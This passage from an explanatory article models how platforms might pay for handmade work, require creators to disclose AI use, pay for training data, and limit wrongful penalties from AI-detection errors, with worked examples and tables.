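creator's pay = creator's share × (demand for that kind of work ÷ supply of it)^α

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly pay responds to a shortage. Chaimanowong uses ½ in the examples. In the simplest one, half the audience wants one kind of picture and half wants another, but the AI produces the first kind 90 per cent of the time. If a handmade picture costs $15, the formulas give these results:

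| | No bonus | $9 bonus for pictures that earn about $20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade pictures, share of total | 5% | 20% |
| Pictures of the neglected kind, share of total | 14% | 28% |
| Pay for a picture of the neglected kind, before any bonus | $28 | $20 |
| Profit from making one by hand | $13 | $14 |
| Average profit from using AI | $13 | $14 |

The bonus brings more people into the neglected half of the market until working by hand once again pays the same as using AI. About two in every seven bonus payments go to AI pictures that happen to be of the neglected kind. Even so, the platform's profit rises by about 2 per cent, because more people find something they like.

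The benefit can grow over time if AI companies train new models on what the site publishes. Chaimanowong simulated ten rounds of this retraining with an audience with two main tastes. Without a bonus, the work drifted towards a midpoint that few people wanted. The best bonus tested raised the platform's total profit over the ten rounds by about 8 per cent.

But once AI is good enough, the platform earns more by not paying a bonus. If the AI in the picture example produced the neglected kind 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the platform would profit most by paying nothing and letting everyone use AI.

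The result also depends on how much revenue the platform keeps. It keeps 85 per cent in the picture example and 90 per cent in the simulation, though Chaimanowong puts the usual figure for companies like Meta and YouTube at 30 to 45 per cent. In the picture example, the bonus costs the platform more than it brings in if its share is below about 64 per cent. (This keeps the paper's assumption that a handmade picture costs as much as it would have earned before AI.)

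A bigger problem is that nobody in the model can upload in bulk. On a real site, someone who posted 100 AI pictures could expect about ten to be of the neglected kind and would collect around $90 in bonuses for almost no work. The site would probably need to combine the bonus with an upload limit.

### When creators admit to using AI

Platforms can also change what AI work earns by having creators label it, if creators do so honestly. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* compares a platform that relies on its own AI detector with one that also requires creators to disclose AI use and can penalise those it catches hiding it.

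Suppose an unlabelled piece brings in $100, of which the platform keeps 30 per cent. Making it by hand costs $50, and making an equally good version with AI costs $25. The detector catches 60 per cent of hidden AI work. When it does, the audience values the piece less for being AI-generated, and then a further 20 per cent less for the deception. The table shows the creator's average profit when there is no further penalty.

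| Value the audience puts on labelled AI work | Work by hand | Use AI and hide it | Use AI and disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of full value | $20 | $33.24 | $38 |
| 70% | $20 | $26.52 | $24 |
| 50% | $20 | $19.80 | $10 |

Creators disclose their AI use if their audience hardly minds it, hide it if their audience minds somewhat more, and work by hand if their audience strongly dislikes it. An $8 fine for each hidden AI piece that the detector catches would be enough to make hiding AI the worse choice for every creator.

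The platform may not want to charge this penalty, though, because it earns money from hidden AI work too. In the model, the most profitable penalty starts high, falls as AI improves and eventually reaches zero. Once AI work is valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit because it labels more work that would have earned full price, so the platform has a financial reason not to improve detection.

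Requiring creators to disclose AI use raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. It always reduces the amount of unlabelled AI work, but it also reduces creators' total profit, even when the platform gains.

A voluntary label does much less without a detector. In the example, hiding AI would then earn $45 whatever the audience thinks, so even creators in the top row would hide it. Spotify's song credits rely on artists to declare AI use, and the company admits that "the absence of a credit doesn’t mean AI wasn’t used", according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. As that title indicates, YouTube no longer relies on creators alone to disclose AI use.

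### Payment for training data

Many creators want AI companies to pay for the work they train their models on. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that these payments can raise creators' incomes but still leave them selling less of their own work.

In one model, a platform such as a stock-image site sells work by two creators, one better than the other, and also sells AI-generated work. It trains the AI on both creators' work and loses access to that work if they leave. If creators earn money only from sales, the platform has to keep their prices low enough for the weaker one to sell something and stay. If it also pays them a share of the AI revenue, the weaker creator will stay even without selling anything. The platform can then raise the price of human-made work and steer customers to the AI.

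The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which creators receive 30 per cent of the revenue. It uses 1,000 customers and prices of a few dollars.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI work | 602 | 925 |
| Sales by the stronger creator | 349 | 75 |
| Sales by the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Price of AI work | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Price of human-made work | $3.51 | $6.25 |
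| Stronger creator's income | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker creator's income | $52 | $763 |
| Platform's income after paying creators | $4,289 | $3,889 |

The AI is equally good and costs customers the same in both cases, so the shift comes entirely from the higher price of human-made work. Both creators are much better off. Customers are worse off because they either pay more for human-made work or switch to AI work at the highest price they would accept. In this example the platform also earns 9 per cent less, so it wouldn't pay for training data unless a law required it. If the AI is hard to steer towards what a customer wants, the weaker creator can keep some sales.

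The model takes the quality of each creator's work as given, so it doesn't show whether paying creators for AI training makes them work more carefully. But it gives some reason to doubt that it does. The two creators split the AI money equally, and the weaker one can keep receiving half even if their work barely improves the AI, so anyone paid this way has little reason to spend longer on a piece.

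Payment by volume could encourage low-effort work more directly. Chaimanowong describes a fund through which the stock-image site Shutterstock shares revenue from AI training in proportion to how much each person has contributed. Without good AI detection, Chaimanowong warns, this kind of payment could encourage people to upload AI-generated work in bulk. At a hypothetical rate of one cent an image, 1,000 AI pictures would bring in $10 even if nobody bought one.

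### False accusations and other harm

Some YouTube creators who make their videos without AI but never appear on camera say the company's campaign against AI slop is hurting them. They complain that YouTube's algorithm now favours channels with a visible host, according to Constantin's report on the removals. These complaints don't establish how many creators have lost views or whether the algorithm is the cause.

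YouTube's rules on reused material make it harder for faceless creators to defend themselves. A channel that uses other people's clips can earn money if its owner appears in the videos or explains what they added. If reviewers can't clearly tell that the owner made the content, YouTube may stop paying the whole channel. Faceless creators can record an explanation, but the extra time lowers the return on honest work too.

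Even rare mistakes by reviewers can affect many creators. YouTube shares revenue with more than 3 million creators through its Partner Program. Suppose 5 per cent of them break the rules on repetitive content, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of these but also wrongly penalise 1 per cent of everyone else. They would penalise 135,000 creators correctly and 28,500 wrongly, so about one in six of those penalised would be innocent. If only 1 per cent broke the rules, more than half would be innocent. So if a platform drives out most offenders, its reviewers need to become more accurate to keep that share from rising.

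YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like AI slop. Viewers are good judges of whether they enjoyed a video, but they often can't tell whether AI made it. If the ratings affect pay, a human animator with a smooth, artificial-looking style could lose money.

Wrongly labelling a track as AI-generated can harm its creator even without a formal penalty. Music Business Worldwide cites a study in which listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated, even when a person had composed it. At the low error rate Deezer gives for its detector, it could still wrongly flag nine or ten human-made tracks a day, or some 3,500 a year. The disclosure model leaves out this harm because it assumes that falsely accused creators can clear their names at no cost.

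Rules against AI can also penalise good work. If no part of a song is human-made, a musician who spends 40 hours generating, comparing and rearranging AI recordings gets nothing from YouTube's subscription money, just like someone who uploads the first result. YouTube's video rules are fairer in this respect because they depend on whether each video offers something of its own, but they leave more to a reviewer's judgement.

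Newcomers have the most to lose when a service stops recommending AI work. An established act that gets half its plays from recommendations would keep the other half, while a beginner who gets 95 per cent of their plays that way would keep only 5 per cent. The rule would stop many people who upload songs in bulk, but it would also make it very hard for a beginner with one good AI-generated song to find an audience.
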